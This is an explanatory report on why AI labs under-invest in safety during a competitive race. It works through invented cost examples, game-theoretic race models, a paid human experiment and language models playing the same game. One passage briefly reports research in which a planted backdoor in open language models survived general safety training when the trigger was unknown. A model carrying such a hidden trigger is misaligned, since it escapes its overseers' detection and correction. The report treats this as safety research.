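# How to make safety pay in a decades-long AI research race

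## What would it mean for safety to pay, and why does it often not?

In an AI race, organisations compete to build more capable artificial intelligence sooner than their rivals. Most of them are companies, and those that build the most capable models of their time are called frontier labs. Capability work is the research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work is the research, testing and precautions meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Both need the same engineers, computer chips and time, so a precaution usually takes some of these away from capability work. The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up by taking a precaution.

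Safety pays when a lab that takes a precaution ends up at least as well off as if it had skipped it. The difficulty comes from precautions that are worth having for the world but lose money for the lab that takes them.

A hypothetical lab has just finished training a model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for three more months (all figures here are invented). The tests cost $100 million in staff and computing. Waiting forgoes $1 billion of revenue and raises the chance that a rival releases a comparable model first by 20 percentage points. The first-mover prize, the extra gain from reaching a capability before rivals do, is worth $5 billion. Testing cuts the chance of an embarrassing fault, which would cost the lab $3 billion in lost customers, from 30% to 10%. It also cuts the chance of a disaster doing $2 trillion of damage from 0.5% to 0.3%. But the lab is worth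 only $100 billion, so that is the most it can lose.

| Expected effect of three months' testing ($ billion) | For the lab | For everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Revenue forgone (assuming users lose about what they would have paid) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Worse odds of the first-mover prize | −1.0 | 0 |
| Fewer embarrassing faults | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Smaller chance of disaster | +0.2 | +4.0 |
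| Total | −1.3 | +3.5 |

The world gains $3.5 billion from the tests but the lab loses $1.3 billion, so a lab that counts only its own gains and losses releases early. Two rows account for the gap. The disaster row contains an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. In the prize row, the lab's rival gains what the lab loses by waiting, so the loss counts fully in the lab's decision but cancels out in the world's total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a formal race model around the same two effects.

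Real labs care about more than profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out much of this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. They treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a bad case. They do not find that assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

### The race in late 2026

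The real sums are far larger than the invented ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the main American competitors, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them by offering models that anyone can download. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own much of the computing, expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering, according to *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments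 by the company, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion of that expected by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $81 billion. A company with bills like these has to keep growing to meet them, so any pause in releases costs it more than the lost sales.

### Why safety is underpaid

Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of the evidence, gives the example of a system that lets someone fabricate intimate images of another person. The victim has no contract or subscription with the developer, so they can't penalise it by cancelling. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and AI can cause all three kinds. Askell and colleagues add that harm can fall on people not yet born,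 who have no way to penalise the developer.

The risk of a catastrophe big enough to hit the lab itself is a weaker incentive for safety than it seems. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that strikes all competitors equally does nothing to deter the race, because the loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. A lab that expects to suffer the disaster whoever releases first gains little by holding back. It has more reason to hold back if it believes that its own restraint would lower the total risk.

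How much a company gains by being first also matters. Askell and colleagues list the usual sources of a first-mover advantage: patents and secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and an early claim on scarce chips, data and talent. They also take seriously the advantages of arriving late. A later company can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that were true of AI, a company would lose little by taking three months to test.

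There is little evidence on how much a lab loses by waiting. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) has a half-life of six to twelve months. Taken literally, this means a three-month delay would erase about 16% to 29% of the lead. The note also argues that switching costs last much longer, because customers have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, deep into their software pipelines. These are an analyst's judgements about one company. If they are roughly right, the main benefit of being first is the customers a lab signs up while it leads, so a delay hurts most when many customers are choosing a supplier.

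Buyers and funders also have trouble telling how safe a model is. Customers cannot inspect a neural network themselves, and test scores can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

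Labs publish little that would help buyers judge safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report on safety and related qualities. The average score on an index of developers' transparency rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Outside evaluators could fill the gap, but Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports doubts about their independence, since some have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of investors and funders. The lab in the example therefore has a second problem. It can announce that its model is safe after three months of careful testing, but a rival can announce the same after three days, and buyers who cannot tell the difference will pay both labs the same.

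### Ordinary accidents and catastrophic risk

These obstacles are much weaker for some failures than for others. An ordinary accident, such as bad advice from a chatbot, is a failure that mainly harms the product's users and its maker. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm so large that it falls mostly on outsiders and exceeds what the developer could pay.

Preventing ordinary accidents already partly pays for businesses, and competition can even increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, which hurts the agency's reputation. In the model, an agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the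 extra cost caused by imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. An agency that invests in safety has fewer accidents and lower costs, so it takes sales from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every agency but the provider recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees. Tsoy limits the argument to "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risks. The argument is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that accidents cost the agencies money, which happens only if customers or regulators notice them.

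Some evidence suggests that safety failures can hurt AI companies financially. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors that a safety failure could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. It is hard to say how much effect such fears have. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI. But far more people were using AI by then, and the count depends on what journalists cover.

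These incentives mostly disappear when the risk is catastrophic. Customers punish a bad product by buying something else next time, which works for recurring faults that everyone survives. Courts can take only what a company has, so, as Askell and colleagues point out, the company will give too little weight to the worst outcomes. In the example, the lab could lose at most $100 billion in a $2 trillion disaster, so it counts only five cents of every dollar of damage.

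The boundary depends on the size of the company. A lab worth $1.4 trillion can in principle pay damages for far more harm than one worth $100 billion, so it has more reason to avoid causing harm. But much of that value comes from investors' expectations of future profit, and it could vanish in the same event that caused the claims.

### How large is the safety tax?

Some safety work makes a product more reliable with no net downside for the developer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes models better at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmful requests. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews older studies in which this training lowered the performance of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)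 and raised it in models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Canale draws no conclusion about current frontier models.

Machine-learning researchers often use "safety tax" more narrowly, to mean the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. There is no tax if the score holds or rises.

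Studies differ on whether making a model safer makes it less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training them on either of two safety datasets made them safer but less accurate, although an earlier study had found that one of those datasets improved reasoning on some tests. Developers have since looked for methods that sacrifice less accuracy. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data and reports only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to add and does little damage to performance.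 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no basis for assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

So the performance part of the tax looks modest and partly avoidable, at least for faults that developers already know about. This may not hold for unknown faults. In one of Canale's experiments, open models of up to 72 billion parameters had a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Training removed the backdoor quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but when the trainer didn't, the backdoor survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes.

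None of these studies estimates what delay costs a lab. In the example, delay accounts for $2 billion of the $2.1 billion that testing costs the lab, and none of the total comes from reduced model performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lab that holds back a release for more tests may lose customers to less cautious competitors, but it does not estimate the loss. A better training method can nearly eliminate the loss in performance without reducing the cost of delay.

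### What a lever can change

Anyone who wants the lab to choose the tests has to provide it with $1.3 billion or change its calculation in some other way. The available options differ in which part of the calculation they change.

- The reward for safe conduct. Customers, funders or governments can pay more to a lab that tests, through higher prices, grants, contracts or prizes. A premium of $1.3 billion closes the gap.
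- The price of unsafe conduct. Fines, taxes, insurance premiums and liability belong here. Liability for the disaster alone would not do it: the lab would need to stand to lose $750 billion, seven and a half times everything it has. A charge of $1.3 billion for releasing untested would work, because the lab pays it before anything goes wrong.
- The cost of safety. Suppose that better tools or subsidised computing let the lab finish the same tests in one month, and that the losses from delay shrink in proportion. The cost falls from $2.1 billion to about $0.77 billion, just under the $0.8 billion that the lab gains from testing. Safety then pays with no outside reward, provided the quicker tests catch as much.
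- The size of the prize. A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once, makes the rivals wait too. The lab no longer gives up its chance of being first, and the gap shrinks to $0.3 billion.
- What others can observe. Audits, incident reports and disclosure put no money in the table by themselves, but the other levers depend on them. A customer cannot pay extra for tests that nobody can confirm, and a regulator cannot fine a lab for skipping them unseen. Rivals need the same information before they will restrain themselves together. Askell and colleagues count trust between developers among the conditions that make such cooperation likelier, along with small losses for a lab whose restraint the others fail to match.

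## What do models and experiments say makes competitors cut corners?

The lab that loses $1.3 billion by testing its model takes its rivals' behaviour as given. In a real race, the rivals face the same choice, and each lab's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. All the labs may prefer that everyone test for three months, even though none of them would gain by testing alone.

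### Skimping on safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model that later papers on AI races often return to. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

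A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e is roughly the share of the prize it misses by coming second. The other parameter, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a contest where capabilities often differ by several. If μ is 0.1, dropping precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

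Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. The winner's AI works with probability s whoever wins, and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e if the AI is its own. Winning is therefore worth s·e more than losing, and the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
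3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s·e/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Adding a competitor makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions cause the disaster. Each team therefore has less reason to take precautions, while speed remains no less useful to it. Halving enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five.

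Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by their result about information. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, so its AI would work with probability s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up won't overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can keep its lead only if s is at most Δ/e. A leader can therefore be careful when its lead is comfortable, but has to drop most of its precautions to stay in front when the lead is narrow.

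With two teams and e = 0.5, the leader needs a lead of 0.5 before it can afford complete safety, and two random draws between 0 and 1 are that far apart only a quarter of the time. When nobody knew the gap, both teams were completely safe. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for μ = 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
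|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 66.7% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Everyone's | 66.7% | 83.3% | 41.7% | 67.2% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks, and this can be more dangerous than every team knowing every other team's capability. This is also the only case in which adding teams can lower the risk. If μ is high enough, a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

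The harmful knowledge in this model is about who is ahead. The teams learn nothing about each other's precautions that they couldn't work out for themselves, so the result is not a case against safety audits. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement between teams would need. Still, AI companies publish many capability scores, and these show when a race is close.

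### More competitors, and racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the number of competitors matters, but for a different reason. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

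They also find a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. In markets below that size, firms expect to gain from AGI. In the University of Chicago's account of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

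Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Nine firms are racing, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which a tenth firm would lose 300 even if it stayed out. If the tenth firm joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 42%, but the firm gets a one-in-ten chance at a prize of 200 if there is no catastrophe. Staying out is worth −120 on average. Joining is worth about −114, which is −126 from the catastrophe plus 11.6 from the prize. The firm would much prefer that nobody raced, which is worth 0, but it can't stop the others, so it joins.

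This matters for policies that restrict computing power or other inputs. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety, so restricting resources there could backfire. The model also gives a self-interested reason for executives to ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by the University of Chicago, says a company may want industry-wide constraints because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up.

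Theorists disagree about whether the threat of a worse catastrophe would make competitors stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though the expected value is negative, and argues that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. It contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The results differ because Abraham and colleagues model players who have yet to start and can still choose to cooperate, whereas in the suicide-region model the race is under way and a player who waits expects the rival to deploy regardless.

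In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms have more reason to wait, because safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that they don't control. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the current level of safety. According to Gan's summary, racing in this game can continue forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

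In the model, two equally advanced firms pause when they are slightly past the safe level of capability and race when they are far past it, probably because a small gap closes soon and a large one would take too long to wait out. Faster safety research doesn't reliably stop the race. In a version of the model where danger grows in proportion to the gap, both firms racing is still an equilibrium even if safety improves almost as fast as the maximum rate for capability.

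### How much is the prize, and how much the shared danger?

Gan uses a model of three labs to try to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of danger that falls on others. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research (fixed at 5%) and serving customers. The danger rises with capability and with each advance, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. An extra month lets the labs learn more about safety before each dangerous step, but it also exposes them for longer to the systems they already have.

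Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A lab accepts the delay only if that value exceeds a hurdle. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is just r, the discount rate, here 0.25% a month. All the labs arrive together, so nobody's odds of winning get worse. For a lab that is racing, the hurdle is

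N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The first term is 0.75% a month, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds and so needs three times the benefit before it will wait. The second term is the incentive to win the prize, 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5% a month. Together they add up to about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

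| Three labs | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

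The prize contest accounts for an average of 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on what Gan changes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes labs count all the danger they add, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs three times as much reason to give up any private gain, including the prize.

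The result most relevant to rewarding safety is that labs in Gan's model race harder when all of them are forced to do more safety work. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% of computing cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75.0% to 53.6%, because the labs respond to the safer conditions by increasing capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the danger somewhat, but the labs have as much to gain from hurrying as before.

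Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions, and some of the outputs follow closely from them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, and chose κ to produce that result. The prize has to be powerful because nothing else in the model could explain such a fast race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, labs would exceed the assumed speed even without the contest, just from impatience and from ignoring the danger to others. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

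The common rule in the table is also extreme, because devoting 0.06% of computing to capability research is close to a halt. The labs' payoffs leave out revenue from customers, so the model can't be used to judge whether a company with Anthropic's computing bills would survive a race of nearly six years. The 12-month limit looks more like something governments might attempt. It still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, but only to 47%.

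Gan broadly agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the number of labs. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. But each of Gan's labs has its own computing, so an extra lab adds resources instead of dividing a fixed total. If each extra lab also adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

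The effect of openness depends on what is shared and on whether competitors are trying to beat each other or to keep to an agreed speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, open information makes things worse, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind becomes reckless. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace of the common rule. Each lab receives everything its rivals discover, so none can get ahead and no lab gains by hurrying. Real publication is late and incomplete, and Gan notes that it also reaches foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh, according to Gan's summary, find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace.

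### What people did when paid to race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a race when they were paid according to the result. Participants were recruited online, matched in pairs and told to act as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round. If both played Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both played Unsafe, each got 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6.

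The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could also lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. But people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

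The researchers added the 10% group later, and its rate was 64%. The difference is modest for a sixfold change in risk, and it may partly reflect who took part. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group and 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits and accounted for the pairing of players.

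Players earned less because they didn't respond to risk. At the 60% level, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each, compared with about 27 each if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 5. The theory describes the same trap, and people seem to have fallen into it often.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not confirm their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their opponent. For a player who had just played Safe and stood at an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This finding is exploratory, and when they let each pair have its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the estimate fell to about 1.3 times, just short of statistical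 significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

The evidence that falling behind makes players cut corners is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

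The design also limits what we can conclude about competition. Every participant had a rival and the same prize, so there is no comparison group that worked without a competitor. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so at the 90% level players could do well by deliberately staying just behind their rival. That strategy would not protect them from a catastrophe that hits everyone.

### Language models in the same race

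Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the two-player game with seven AI language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), compared with 56% for humans. The rate was 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 22% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The models played differently from one another in ways the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues ran a clustering program on each player's first five rounds. It found eleven common patterns, but 13% of the records fit none of them, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. The humans showed all eleven patterns, while nearly all the records of some models fell into two or three. Some models also reacted to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, played Unsafe almost every time when the risk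 was low and almost never when it was high. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to the humans in how strongly its opponent's last move predicted its own next move.

One sentence in the prompt, telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Most features of the race had a smaller effect. Among the human players, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

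It is unclear whether the seven models understood the game. The researchers gave a full comprehension test to a small open model that wasn't one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17%.

Pham and colleagues also ran pilots with three, four and five players, which could in principle test whether more competitors means less safety. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. But each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the pilots neither support nor contradict the theory. The study as a whole does show that one set of payoffs can produce almost any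 level of caution, depending on who is playing and what instructions they have.

### What an incentive would have to change

The models and the human experiment point to different targets for anyone who wants safety to pay.

| Source | Why cutting corners pays | What an incentive would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Coming second is costly, and skipping precautions buys a real lead | Give runners-up a share of the gains, or make precautions quicker |
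| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Many firms compete, and staying out protects nobody | Reduce the number of racers, or bind them all |
| Gan | A head start improves the odds of the prize, and others bear most of the danger | Make a head start worth less, or limit everyone's speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Capability is already far ahead of safety | Take effect while the gap is still small |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The rival has just done it | Let each competitor see that the others are being careful |

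The right-hand column doesn't include a payment for safety work, although Gan's 25% safety share does cut the danger by more than 21 points. With such a payment, labs still have the same reason to hurry, and they use part of the added safety to go faster. A reward does more if a lab loses it by racing ahead. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that harsher penalties work, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed nothing. But the participants were playing for a couple of pounds, so that result is hard to apply to a company with lawyers and a risk department.

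Nobody has measured the quantities these results depend on. There is no estimate of e for Google or of μ for training a large model, and Gan's κ comes from an assumption about how fast labs would race. PitchBook's estimate of how fast a benchmark lead fades is one of the few figures that bear on what a head start is worth. The models are therefore better at showing the direction of a change's effect than its size. Even the direction can depend on details, as with openness and resource limits.

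The games also assume that safety always slows a lab down or costs it money. That fits a three-month delay for testing, but not precautions against ordinary accidents that make a product more reliable. In Tsoy's model, competitors spend more on such precautions to win customers. The games also treat each lab as a single decision-maker with one goal, leaving out staff who might quit, customers who might leave and courts that might intervene. Most of them have one finish line and one prize, while the companies now racing release a new model every few months and expect to be selling them for years.

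## Does a race lasting decades make safety easier or harder to reward?

A company that expects to compete for twenty years must consider how its rivals will respond to what it does this year. In a race with a single finish line, any response may come too late to matter. Game theorists call the longer contest a repeated game. Repetition can make restraint profitable even when nobody enforces it, as long as the gains arrive year after year and no single move can win everything.

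### How repetition sustains restraint

In this example with invented figures, two labs choose each year between careful development and racing. Each earns 3 a year if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the careful lab earns nothing. Over a single year, a lab earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and earn 1.

In a longer contest, each lab can follow a rule called a grim trigger: stay careful as long as the rival does, and race for ever once the rival has raced. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on next year's earnings compared with this year's. A lab that is tempted to race compares two streams of earnings:

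1. Staying careful brings 3 every year, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).
2. Racing brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Staying careful is worth at least as much when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Suppose the labs discount next year's money by 5% and see a 10% chance each year that the race ends, after which they earn nothing more. Then δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and restraint holds because staying careful is worth 20.7 and racing only 10.9. But if being the only lab to race brings 20 instead of 5, the threshold for δ rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 0.895. Racing is now worth 25.9, so restraint fails even though the race is expected to last just as long.

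| Yearly chance that the race ends | Average time left | δ | Largest one-year dash that restraint can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 0.475 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 5 years | 0.76 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.855 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.903 | 21.5 |
| 0% | No end | 0.95 | 41 |

A longer race lets the labs resist a bigger temptation to dash, up to a limit. At this discount rate, the grim trigger cannot deter a dash worth more than 41, even if the race never ends.

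The example also assumes that each lab sees immediately what the other has done. If a breach goes unnoticed for two years, a lab that cheats collects 5 twice, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The labs must also be unsure when the race will end. If both know the final year, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Finally, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a lab that can gain an unbeatable lead by racing ahead, because it has no reason to fear what its rivals do next year.

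Labs may never begin to show restraint, even when they could sustain it. If two labs each expect the other to race, both will race, and neither gains by holding back alone.

### A near prize and a distant one

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races whose prize is close with races whose prize is far off. It appeared in a journal in 2020 as *To Regulate or Not*. Fernández Domingos and Han used a similar race in an experiment.

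Two teams compete for a prize B, which takes W rounds of careful development. Each round, they also split a smaller income b in proportion to their speeds. A team that plays SAFE pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. A team that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it can finish in W/s rounds. It also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability p if it never takes precautions and p/2 if it skips them half the time.

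The 100 simulated teams in this model tend to copy whoever earns more per round rather than work out their best move, so the result depends on which behaviour spreads. Some teams always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and conditional teams start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move, which is a more forgiving version of the grim trigger.

When the prize is near, it dwarfs the income along the way. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 a round, compared with b = 4. Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for this case:

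- If everyone plays SAFE, the teams earn more on average than if everyone plays UNSAFE when p > 1 − 1/s.
- SAFE tends to displace UNSAFE only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams would all be better off if everyone were safe, but safety doesn't spread. A case with p = 50% shows why. Leaving out the small income b and the cost c, the payoffs per round are:

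| | Against a SAFE rival | Against an UNSAFE rival |
|---|---|---|
| Playing SAFE | 50 | 0 |
| Playing UNSAFE | 75 | 37.5 |

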